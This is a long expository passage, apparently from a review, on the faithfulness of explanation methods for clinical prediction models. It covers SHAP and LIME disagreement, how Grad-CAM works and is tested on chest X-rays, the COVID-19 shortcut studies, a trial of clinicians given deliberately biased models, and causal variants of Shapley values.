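Models with about the same accuracy can still get different explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review, describes work by Stenwig and colleagues on several models that predict death in intensive care. The SHAP rankings often differed between models and often conflicted with medical knowledge. As with the three Alzheimer's networks, the models may use different features, or the explanation method may have misdescribed the models.

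Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tried to find out whether such disagreement comes from the models or from the explanation method. They trained 85 models on each of two non-clinical datasets, house prices and wine quality, kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, and explained them with SHAP and LIME. When SHAP ranked different features first for two models, they checked whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. It was not in 76% of such cases for house prices and 66% for wine quality, so the disagreement seemed to come mostly from SHAP rather than from the models.

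LIME showed the opposite pattern. It ranked the same feature first for nearly every pair of the 27 wine models, which came from two different families. That feature may truly dominate, or LIME may hide real differences between the models. Spieker and colleagues don't settle which.

The team also found that between 26% and 33% of the features that SHAP or LIME scored near zero still shifted the prediction or the explanation when nudged. SHAP can give such scores without being wrong, as the linear formula φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) shows. A patient whose lactate is exactly average gets a lactate score of zero even if the coefficient is large, in which case nudging her lactate would still change her predicted risk a lot. The score measures how far her current lactate has moved the prediction from the average, not how far the prediction would move if her lactate changed. Doctors should therefore not take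 a score of zero to mean that a feature doesn't matter.

A model's builder can also make attributions misleading, so a hospital should not accept a vendor's own charts as proof of what the model uses.

In *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2024) compared the output of two popular explanation methods with the triggers of deterioration logged in two hospital record datasets. They also examined consistency and the effect on clinical workflow, and they summarized their verdict in the subtitle, "Untrustworthy but could be useful". Comparison with recorded triggers is a sensible test if a doctor wants to know why a patient is getting worse, but it can't establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because the model may not have relied on the trigger.

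*AI-driven analysis by identifying risk factors of VL relapse*, a paper on a parasitic disease in people with HIV, summarises two of the conditions under which Brankovic and colleagues would trust an explanation. The first is that the same influential relationships appear consistently across different kinds of model. The weakness of this condition, as the wine models show, is that agreement can come from the explanation method. The second is that changing an observable input changes the model's output. This condition is better because it involves an experiment on the model itself.

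## Heat maps on chest X-rays

A doctor can't interpret a score for a single pixel the way they can interpret a score for blood lactate. A digital chest X-ray usually has about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, which gives a network four million inputs. Explanation methods for images therefore draw their scores as a heat map, so that a doctor can see which regions raised the prediction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, on photographs of everyday objects.

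### How Grad-CAM works

Grad-CAM explains convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image in successive layers. Each layer produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, that each record how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because it detects the most complex patterns and still records their positions, which later layers lose.

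For one X-ray and one finding, such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the method has four steps:

1. Run the X-ray through the network to get its score y for effusion.
2. For each feature map Aᵏ, compute the gradient of y with respect to every cell, and average it over all Z cells. This average, αₖ, is the feature map's weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results cell by cell.
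4. Replace negative totals with zero and stretch the grid to the size of the X-ray.

In symbols,

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

where i and j run over the rows and columns of the grid, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero.

An imaginary network has two feature maps of four cells each. Map 1 responds to hazy white areas and has a weight of 0.5. Map 2 responds to clear, air-filled lung and has a weight of −0.2, because clear lung is evidence against effusion.

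| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted total | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Upper right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Lower left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lower right | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The doctor sees a bright patch at the lower left, but not that the clear lung at the top lowered the score, because step 4 removed the negative totals. Selvaraju and colleagues drop these totals because in a photograph they probably belong to other objects, and keeping them sometimes made the map cover more than the target object. Dropping them makes sense for finding a dog in a photograph, but a network also uses evidence against a disease to reach its score.

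The averaging in step 2 can also mislead. If the score depended on map 1 only in the lower right cell, with a gradient of 2 there and 0 in the other three cells, the average would still be 0.5 and the heat map would look the same. Its bright patch would then be in a cell where a small change in map 1 would not affect the score.

This can't happen in networks that average each feature map and then add up the averages with fixed weights, because the gradient is then the same in every cell. DenseNet-121, a common choice for chest X-rays, has this design. The weighted totals then add up to the score, apart from a constant (here −0.6 − 0.6 + 2.0 + 0.1 = 0.9), so the map before clipping shows exactly how much each cell contributes to the score in the last step. It doesn't show exactly how much each pixel contributes, because each cell of the last layer depends on a large area of the X-ray.

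The grid is also coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. When it is stretched over a full-size chest film, each cell covers about 2.5 by 3 cm, which is large enough to contain a whole lung nodule.

Selvaraju and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM maps looked very similar to maps made by covering parts of the picture one at a time and recording the drop in the score, which takes far more computation. This similarity is evidence of faithfulness, though the comparison was only visual. They also used Grad-CAM to draw boxes around objects in a standard set of photographs. The boxes were wrong for 56.5% of the photographs, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients. Both figures include the 30.4% of photographs where the network named the wrong object. These results show that Grad-CAM is fairly good at finding objects.

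### Maps from networks with random weights

The weight randomisation test checks whether a map changes when random numbers replace the network's learned weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ran the test on a large network trained on photographs and on small networks trained on handwritten digits and items of clothing, randomising the weights layer by layer, starting from the output.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on their way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network the team destroyed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get sharper detail, failed for the same reason. The maps that failed looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without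 using any network.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the scores changed almost at once, so regions that had counted in favour of the label no longer reliably did. Someone viewing an overlay that shows only the size of the scores would miss the sign changes.

The team also tested networks trained on shuffled labels, without altering their weights afterwards. These networks memorised the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on their training images but doing no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The medical equivalent would be a network that had memorised randomly assigned diagnoses and still produced convincing heat maps of the lungs.

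Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test less clearly than later papers often assume. By one measure, the structural similarity index, its maps for photographs stayed about as similar to the originals after randomisation as those of the two methods that failed. The results also changed on medical images. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (air that has leaked around the lung) and one for pneumonia. A method passed if its maps before and after randomisation were less alike than its maps for two different X-rays.

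Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both sets. The other five methods failed on pneumothorax, and two of them also failed on pneumonia. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had looked useless on photographs, though the pass rule there was different. This fits Yona and Greenfeld's finding that the outcome depends on the task.

Researchers still use the test, sometimes to draw conclusions it can't support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image network, found little similarity between the maps before and after, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But passing the test doesn't show that a map highlights the right region.

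### Comparison with radiologists' outlines

Most medical studies instead check heat maps by comparing them with the outline that a radiologist draws around the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues made the most thorough comparison in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (preprint 2021, journal version 2022). They note that many large vendors of chest X-ray software display the location of a finding alongside the prediction, so it matters whether the location is right.

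They tested seven methods on ten findings, with a test set of 668 X-rays. For each combination of method and network design, they trained 30 networks and combined them. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely people agree with each other. The team used two measures. The first was overlap:

IoU = area inside both outlines / area inside either outline

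The second measure was the hit rate, which is how often the brightest point on the map falls inside the reference outline. The two measures can give very different results. In one example, a map for pleural effusion had an overlap of only 0.078 but still scored a hit.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' (95% interval 18.1% to 35.0%) and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (15.0% to 43.2%). It did worst on lung lesions, which are small, with an overlap 76.2% lower than the radiologists'. On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was 56.1% higher. The radiologists were also far from perfect overlap, with a best average of 0.72, for an enlarged heart.

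The most puzzling result is for support devices, such as tubes. The networks detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point on the map was on the device only 35.7% of the time. The networks may have used something else in the image that tends to appear with a tube, or they may have used the tube itself, and the map's 14 by 14 grid was too coarse to trace such a thin line.

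A poor match may mean that the network uses the wrong region and the map shows this accurately, or that the network uses the right region and the map misrepresents it. Saporta and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish between the two. They call the second case a "nightmare scenario", because a hospital would reject a sound network.

A close match between the heat map and the radiologist's outline is also ambiguous. If a network identifies pneumonia from a mark in the corner of the X-ray, but the map highlights the lungs whatever the network does, the map will match the outline and still misrepresent what the network used. Arun and colleagues provide evidence that this is a real danger. They scored each map by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is high when the bright pixels fall inside the diseased region and few fall outside it. They also scored a substitute that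 was the same for every X-ray, the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data.

| Score for finding the disease | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average outline is the same for every patient and doesn't depend on any network, so it can't explain a network's predictions. But it beat seven of the eight methods on pneumonia, because pneumonia tends to appear in the same places. The exception was XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels. XRAI was the best method on both datasets, but it failed the weight randomisation test on both.

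Despite that failure, XRAI did depend on the networks to some extent, since its maps found the disease better with trained weights than with random ones. Its regions follow the borders in the image, which probably keeps its maps similar whatever the weights are. Still, a hospital that chose the heat maps radiologists found most accurate would have chosen XRAI, which was less sensitive to the network than Grad-CAM. That choice would have refined only the explanation, making the maps look better without changing the network.

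Arun and colleagues also tested whether two networks with the same design, trained from different random starts, gave similar maps. XRAI did best again. But this test partly conflicts with the previous one, because a map that barely responds to the weights will be stable when the weights change, and the average outline would be perfectly repeatable. Two equally accurate networks may also use different regions, in which case faithful maps should differ. Arun and colleagues' recommendation that anyone who wants to locate disease should train a network to locate it is better supported, since the networks in the last row of the table beat every heat map.

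Newer studies still rely on agreement with doctors. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and rated their plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. They noticed that artefacts drew the highlight in 9% of the maps. All 100 maps came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so the clinicians did not see what the maps look like when the network is wrong, which is when a doctor most needs them. The paper treats the maps as rough localisation.

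*MedicalPatchNet* takes a more promising approach by changing the network. It scores patches of the X-ray separately and combines the scores into a prediction, so the map shows the scores that the network used. Its developers trained it on 223,414 X-rays and compared it with Grad-CAM using the outlines from Saporta and colleagues. Scoring patches separately mostly removes the risk that the map misrepresents the network. If a patch in the corner has a high score, the corner did raise the prediction, and a poor match with the radiologist's outline comes from the network rather than the map. The map still doesn't show what in the patch affected its score.

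### COVID-19 detectors that used shortcuts

In 2020, many research groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) found that such networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of the disease.

Because COVID-19 was new, developers often took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that this was worst-case confounding, in which a network can learn to recognise the dataset without learning anything about the disease. A network that could identify only the source of an X-ray would classify every test image from the same two collections correctly. At a new hospital, where positive and negative X-rays come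 from the same machine, it would do no better than chance. Prescience could also exploit differences between hospitals, but its list of features included the hospital, whereas an X-ray network picks it up from the pixels.

Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how the team built a network representative of those in dozens of published studies, made small changes to it, and audited hundreds of versions on thousands of X-rays. The networks performed worse on new datasets, and the team then looked for the cause. According to *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, they used heat maps and other post-hoc methods, including generative adversarial networks, which can redraw an X-ray to show researchers which alterations affect the detector's output.

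Heat maps were useful here, but the researchers already had a reason for suspicion, and they had many X-rays, several methods and the freedom to run experiments. Maps could also reveal the planted hospital tags on hand X-rays to a tester who suspected them. A doctor with one patient, one map and no warning is in a much weaker position. *Mask of Truth*, a newer study of networks that use unexpected regions of medical images, similarly argues that methods for detecting bias often cover a single type of bias and depend on somebody already knowing about it.

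A heat map also can't show every shortcut a model uses. A difference in overall contrast between two hospitals' machines, for example, has no specific location to highlight, unlike a letter in the corner of the film. If that difference affects how the lungs look, the map may highlight the lungs, and readers may wrongly conclude that the model isn't using a shortcut.

According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI*, DeGrave thought hospitals were unlikely to have used the networks his team tested, mainly because doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with PCR tests. If a hospital had used one and a doctor had objected to its heat map, redrawing the map would not have fixed the network. The developers would have had to retrain it on better data or correct it by marking the regions it should not use, a method covered in a later section.

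### A trial with deliberately biased models

Specialists carried out the COVID-19 audit. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary hospital clinicians could use heat maps to catch a biased model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online survey.

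Each clinician reviewed descriptions of up to nine patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. The first two cases had no model prediction and served as a baseline. The next six included a prediction, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague, as The Hospitalist reports. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

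The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model deliberately biased to predict a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers trained a network to predict age from the X-ray and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat map highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. In the university's example, the patient had no pneumonia and the heat map highlighted the bones, but some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway.

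At baseline, clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with the model's help, with 95% intervals.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The 4.4-point gain combines the effects of the standard model's predictions and its heat maps. Most of it came from the predictions, and the maps added about 1.5 points. The often-quoted loss of 11.3 points is for biased predictions without maps. With maps, clinicians lost 9.1 points, so the maps recovered 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2; the figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding).

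Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. That is slightly too strong, because the interval includes a recovery of up to 7.2 points, nearly two-thirds of the loss, as well as the possibility that the maps made things worse. But even a 7.2-point recovery would leave clinicians about four points less accurate than they were with no model, a poor result for something regulators had hoped would act as a safeguard.

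The maps don't seem to have failed because they were unfaithful. The network had learned to estimate age, and the maps highlighted the bones, as a perfectly faithful map presumably would have. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the maps to be obvious, with the model "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the condition, and had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model.

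A more likely explanation is that the heat maps were hard to interpret. A highlighted collarbone does not tell a doctor that the model is using age. She has to work out that old bones are less dense and that density affects the image. The sentence "this prediction is high because the patient is over 80" would have been much easier to reject. But this can't be the full explanation, because a clinician can see that pneumonia is not in the collarbone without knowing why the model highlighted it. She may have assumed that the model could detect something there that people can't, or that heat maps are often slightly inaccurate. The second assumption would be quite reasonable given Saporta and colleagues' findings about Grad-CAM's accuracy, since misplaced highlighting is weak evidence of a bad model if good models regularly produce it too.

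The participants' training may also have mattered. They were young, with a median age of 34, and were not radiologists. The researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might have understood the maps better. Suman Pal, a hospital doctor who was not involved in the study, called for research on how to train clinicians to recognise the limits of these models. Such training could plausibly help, but the trial did not test this because no group received training. The results for planted signals in dog photographs are not encouraging, since a warning helped people with only one of the methods.

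It is also possible that clinicians noticed the strange maps and followed the prediction anyway. The biased predictions mainly led them to diagnose diseases the patients did not have, and a clinician worried about missing pneumonia may treat it even after seeing a dubious map. Diagnostic accuracy doesn't show whether clinicians missed the problem or noticed it and didn't act on it. In a follow-up trial, researchers could ask clinicians what each map showed before they made a diagnosis, and could give some of them written reasons instead of maps. Experiments in dermatology, covered in a later section, have begun to vary the form of explanations in this way.

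The trial was also limited because it was a survey, with no risk to real patients, and because half of the predictions came from biased models, which is hopefully far more than a hospital would meet. However, another study had a result similar to the small benefit the trial found from heat maps with a good model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with no model, then with a model's prediction, then with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and then to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Reading the scans for the third time might also have helped a little, so the map may not have caused even the 0.8-point gain.

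### The false-hope argument and its reply

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods offer a "false hope" to anyone deciding whether to believe a single prediction. A heat map shows which part of an X-ray influenced the prediction, but the doctor still has to guess what in that area mattered and whether it was a good reason. They would rather rely on rigorous validation of the whole model. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring reply in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't replicate the model's reasoning.

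Hatherley and colleagues are also answering critics who make stronger claims. Cynthia Rudin has argued that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. This shows only that an explanation must leave something out. "The mark in the corner raised the score" omits nearly everything about a network and may still be true. According to Hatherley and colleagues, some critics also hold that any match between an explanation and the model is due to chance. That is false for Grad-CAM on a network like DenseNet-121, because the weighted totals add up to the score.

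The main evidence in favour of heat maps comes from Julian Senoner and colleagues, who gave radiologists a model for detecting lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw heat maps with the predictions than with the predictions alone. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which is the appropriate reliance that Jabbour and colleagues had hoped to see.

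The two studies may have come out differently for several reasons. Senoner's participants were radiologists, who know what a lesion looks like and can check a highlighted spot in seconds. A lesion is also in one place, whereas diagnosing the cause of respiratory failure requires the patient's history and blood tests as well as the X-ray. And overruling a model that has mistaken a rib for a lesion is different from detecting that a model has been using age. Hatherley and colleagues more or less accept this last point, since they argue that explanations can improve clinicians' reliance on models even if explanations aren't a reliable way to detect shortcuts.

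The 4.7-point difference is good evidence that heat maps can help radiologists find lesions, but weak evidence that the maps explained the network's predictions, because a coloured spot over a lesion helps a radiologist whether or not the network used that spot. If the maps helped by marking lesions, a network trained to draw boxes around lesions might help more, since such networks easily beat heat maps in the tests by Arun and colleagues. A trial could settle this by giving a third group of radiologists boxes from a separate network.

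Hatherley and colleagues also argue that critics apply a double standard, because hospitals rely on human experts whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached a judgement. This argument has some merit, but an example in one of their footnotes shows the problem with it. A manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, when he is really worried about his own role. Lack of money may be a good justification, but if the proposer finds the money, the manager will still refuse. Hatherley and colleagues concede that such reasons can't reliably guide action. A heat map over the lungs has the same defect if the network used the corner of the film, because a doctor who relies on the map will check the wrong part of the image.

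They also argue that explanations can help people predict how a model's output will change when its input changes. That would be valuable, and it is a fair test of faithfulness. But their evidence is a general study of decision-making with AI, and it is hard to see how the maps in the Jabbour trial could have had this effect. A clinician would have had to look at a coloured collarbone and predict that the model would give a younger patient with the same lungs a lower pneumonia score.

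They suggest reducing overreliance by, for example, making clinicians wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before seeing the model's. These precautions are sensible, but they would work just as well without a heat map.

The false-hope argument relies too heavily on validation. The COVID-19 detectors had passed a form of validation, but on X-rays from the same collections that had trained them. X-rays from elsewhere exposed the problem, so Ghassemi and colleagues are right that external testing should come first. But a drop in accuracy doesn't tell a developer what to fix, and the heat maps helped DeGrave's team find out. Ghassemi and colleagues' objection to explaining single predictions at the bedside doesn't apply to this use. The Jabbour trial does support that objection. It is only one trial, but it gave clinicians heat maps that pointed away from the lungs, and most of the harm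 from the model's wrong predictions remained.

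## Explanations that follow causal and biological pathways

In the trial with deliberately biased models, a patient's age affected the prediction through bone density, but the heat map showed only the bones. Lists of feature scores can mislead in a similar way when one input influences another. An older patient's blood pressure is often high partly because of her age, but a list scores age and blood pressure separately, with no link between them.

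A causal graph can supply the link. It has an arrow from age to blood pressure, because ageing tends to raise blood pressure, but no arrow back. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, used such a graph to explain a model that predicts survival. They trained the model on 18 demographic and laboratory measurements from 9,932 people in NHANES, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. Like Prescience, the model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

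Wang and colleagues put age, race and sex at the top of the graph. Arrows run from these to a poverty index, and from all four to the health measurements. Related measurements share a node, so systolic and diastolic readings both fall under "blood pressure". The team drew the arrows by hand and estimated their strengths from the survey data. They call the graph an oversimplification "for illustration purposes only".

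### Four ways to divide the credit

An imaginary model adds 2 risk points for each year of age and 4 points for each mmHg of blood pressure, both measured relative to a reference patient. A woman is ten years older than the reference patient, and the extra years have raised her blood pressure by 5 mmHg. She scores 40 points, 20 for age and 20 for blood pressure.

Ordinary SHAP scores do not account for the causal link between age and blood pressure. Changing only the patient's age in the input moves the model's score by 20 points. Changing only her blood pressure also moves it by 20 points, so each feature gets a SHAP score of 20.

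Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) proposed in a paper of that name, use the arrow to decide the order in which features arrive. A Shapley value normally averages a feature's contribution over every possible order. Frye and colleagues give each order π its own weight w(π):

φᵢ = Σ over π of w(π) · [ v(features up to and including i) − v(features before i) ]

Any order that puts an effect before its cause gets a weight of zero. For this woman, that leaves only age followed by blood pressure. The method uses the observational definition of v, so it fills in the normal blood pressure for her age, which is 5 mmHg above the reference. This brings the expected score to 40, and age gets all the credit. Her actual blood pressure is the same as the filled-in value, so it gets 0. If it were 8 mmHg above the reference, it would get 12 points for the 3 mmHg that her age doesn't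 explain.

Causal Shapley values, from Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep every order but change what it means to set a feature:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here "do" means changing the feature in the patient, which also changes whatever that feature affects. Making the woman ten years older also raises her blood pressure, but her age stays the same if only her blood pressure is raised. The interventional definition of ordinary SHAP scores looks similar, but there "do" meant setting one of the model's inputs and leaving the others alone.

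| Order | Points for age | Points for blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then blood pressure | 40 | 0 |
| Blood pressure, then age | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 30 | 10 |

Heskes and colleagues also split each score into direct and indirect parts. Of the 30 points for age, 20 are direct and 10 come through blood pressure. All 10 points for blood pressure are direct.

Shapley Flow gives the credit to arrows instead of features. It treats each arrow as a channel that carries a value from one node to the next. At the start, every node has the reference patient's value. The method then works as follows:

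1. Start at the top of the graph and pick an order for the arrows that leave each node.
2. Follow one path at a time down to the model, updating each node on the way.
3. When the path reaches the model, record how much the output changed, and credit that change to every arrow on the path.
4. Repeat for other orders and average the results.

For the woman, the direct path from age to the model changes the score by 20. The path through blood pressure also changes it by 20, so the arrow from age to blood pressure and the arrow from blood pressure to the model each get 20 points of credit. The order of the paths makes no difference because the model only adds. If the model also gave 10 extra points for being both older and hypertensive, those points would go to whichever path came later, and each path would average 25 over the two orders.

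| Method | Age | Blood pressure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 20 | 20 | How far does the score move if this input changes and the others stay put? |
| Causal Shapley | 30 | 10 | How far does it move, on average over all orders, if this feature changes in the patient and its effects follow? |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 40 | 0 | How much does this feature add once its causes are known? |
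| Shapley Flow | 20 directly, 20 through blood pressure | 20, all passed on from age | By which route does each influence reach the score? |

Asymmetric values would mislead a doctor considering blood pressure tablets for a patient. They give blood pressure 0, yet lowering it by 5 mmHg would take 20 points off her score (her real risk might fall by more or less). Wang and colleagues criticise asymmetric values for missing effects like this. They also object that causal Shapley values give a feature less credit merely because the graph includes something downstream of it. Shapley Flow avoids both problems, but its numbers are easy to double count. Age's arrows carry 40 points and blood pressure's arrow carries 20, so adding them gives 60 for a patient who scored 40.

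The correct way to add up the arrows' credits is to draw a line across the graph that separates the top from the model, and count only the arrows that cross it. A line just above the model crosses the arrows from age and blood pressure to the model, which carry 20 each. A line just below age crosses the arrows from age to the model and to blood pressure, which also carry 20 each, so the total is 40 in both cases. Wang and colleagues require the total to be the same wherever the line is drawn, and an arrow that crosses two such lines to have the same credit for both. They prove that only Shapley Flow satisfies these requirements together with rules for linear combinations and for arrows that have no effect.

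The position of the line also helps determine what these explanations are faithful to. When the line runs just above the model, only the model lies below it, and the credits are the ordinary scores. When it runs just below age, the part being explained also includes the arrow from age to blood pressure, which is an assumption about people. Wang and colleagues say that explanations of this kind are still true to "a 'model'", just a larger one. That description is fair, but the larger model includes more than the prediction model a hospital bought.

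### What the asymmetric question leaves out

Frye and colleagues applied their method to a network that detects seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded as an EEG in 178 time steps. Ordinary scores were spread across the whole second. Asymmetric values, which added the steps in chronological order, fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps. To check these values, the team trained separate classifiers on opening stretches of the signal of different lengths. The classifiers' accuracy closely followed the running total of the asymmetric values, so the later steps did add little information.

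The original network may still have used the later steps. A hospital deciding how long a recording needs to be should look at the asymmetric values, but it needs the ordinary values to check whether interference late in the recording could set off a false alarm.

Frye and colleagues also reverse the usual order to look for unfairness. They simulated college admissions in which most women applied to the more competitive department, and added department to the calculation before gender. When department was the only reason for women's lower admission rate, gender scored about zero. In a second dataset, men also recommended other men through unrecorded referrals, and gender kept some credit. A hospital could use the same method to check whether ethnicity still affects a risk score after accounting for severity of illness, provided its doctors agree that severity is a legitimate reason for scores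 to differ.

### Results for the survival model

For linear versions of the survival model, Wang and colleagues could calculate the correct direct and indirect effects of every feature. They compared each method's results with these effects over 1,000 test cases.

| Mean error on the survey data | Direct effects | Indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| SHAP, observational definition | 1.3 | 0.9 |
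| Asymmetric Shapley | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros for Shapley Flow are limited evidence of its accuracy because the correct indirect effects came from the same graph that the method was given. The test therefore checks the method's arithmetic, not whether the graph is right. The comparison did not include causal Shapley values.

The tree model better shows how much the choice of method matters. Positive scores mean a higher risk of death. For a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old reference person, ordinary SHAP gave age a score of 0.10, and asymmetric values gave it 0.16. The asymmetric score is higher because it includes age's effect through blood pressure. The observational definition gave −0.26, as if being older lowered the risk.

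Age received a negative score because the person had low serum magnesium, and people in the survey with magnesium that low were on average older than 40. When the method added magnesium before age, the prediction therefore reflected someone older, and adding the person's real age lowered it. The score is correct in the sense that the person is younger than their magnesium would suggest, but a doctor would almost certainly take it to describe the effect of ageing.

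### When an arrow is wrong

The direction of the arrow from age to blood pressure is certain because blood pressure can't cause age. Many clinical arrows are less certain. Kidney damage and high blood pressure, for example, can each cause the other. Suppose the imaginary model used creatinine, a marker of kidney function, instead of age, and that creatinine and blood pressure rise together in a fixed ratio in the hospital's data. The numbers stay the same. The model gives 2 points per unit of creatinine and 4 points per mmHg of blood pressure, and creatinine is 10 units above its reference while blood pressure is 5 mmHg above its own.

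| What happened in the patient | Ordinary SHAP | Causal Shapley | Asymmetric Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney damage raised the blood pressure | 20 and 20 | 30 and 10 | 40 and 0 |
| High blood pressure damaged the kidneys | 20 and 20 | 10 and 30 | 0 and 40 |
| Another condition caused both | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 |

(Each cell gives the points for creatinine and then for blood pressure.)

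Every row uses the same model, patient and hospital data. Someone who knew the model's exact formula would still assign credit wrongly if they reversed the causal arrow. None of the faithfulness tests in the opening section would detect this mistake, because they are run on the model and the arrow isn't part of it. Checking the arrow's direction requires evidence about patients, such as a trial that lowers blood pressure and then measures kidney function.

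The last row makes asymmetric values look better than they are. If the model ignored creatinine, causal Shapley values would correctly give it no credit in that row, because changing it would affect neither the patient's blood pressure nor the score. Asymmetric values would still give it half of the credit. Heskes and colleagues point out that asymmetric values cannot distinguish two features with a common cause from two features that influence each other. In real patients, kidney function and blood pressure influence each other. Causal Shapley values allow for that, but Shapley Flow requires a graph without loops, so someone would have to leave out one of the two arrows between them.

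Asymmetric values can change when an arrow that has no effect is added. Heskes and colleagues describe a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is "yes". For an output of 1, each input gets a score of ¼. Adding an arrow of zero strength between the inputs changes the asymmetric values to 0 and ½ but leaves the causal values at ¼. Heskes and colleagues still think asymmetric scoring may suit a chain of events in time, because people tend to blame the root cause.

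Frye and colleagues accept that incorrect causal relationships "would negate the benefits" of their method, and they want a domain expert to check every causal link. They see this as a trade-off for flexibility rather than a flaw. The expert doesn't need to know the whole causal graph, because a single known cause is enough to rule out some orderings of the features. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, makes it practical to use this partial knowledge for both asymmetric and causal Shapley values. The user sorts the features into ordered groups and, for causal values, says whether each group is subject to confounding, meaning that some unmeasured factor influences its members. A doctor can probably sort age, blood pressure and creatinine into groups in a few minutes, but judging confounding is harder because it involves factors that nobody recorded.

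The survival model's causal graph has doubtful arrows from race to blood pressure, magnesium and blood protein. Because of these arrows, asymmetric Shapley values gave race a lot of credit for another survey participant's prediction, while ordinary SHAP gave it little. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between race and these measurements is far more complex than the graph shows. A doctor who saw "race, through magnesium" on a screen might read it as a biological effect, when the arrow could reflect diet or medical care.

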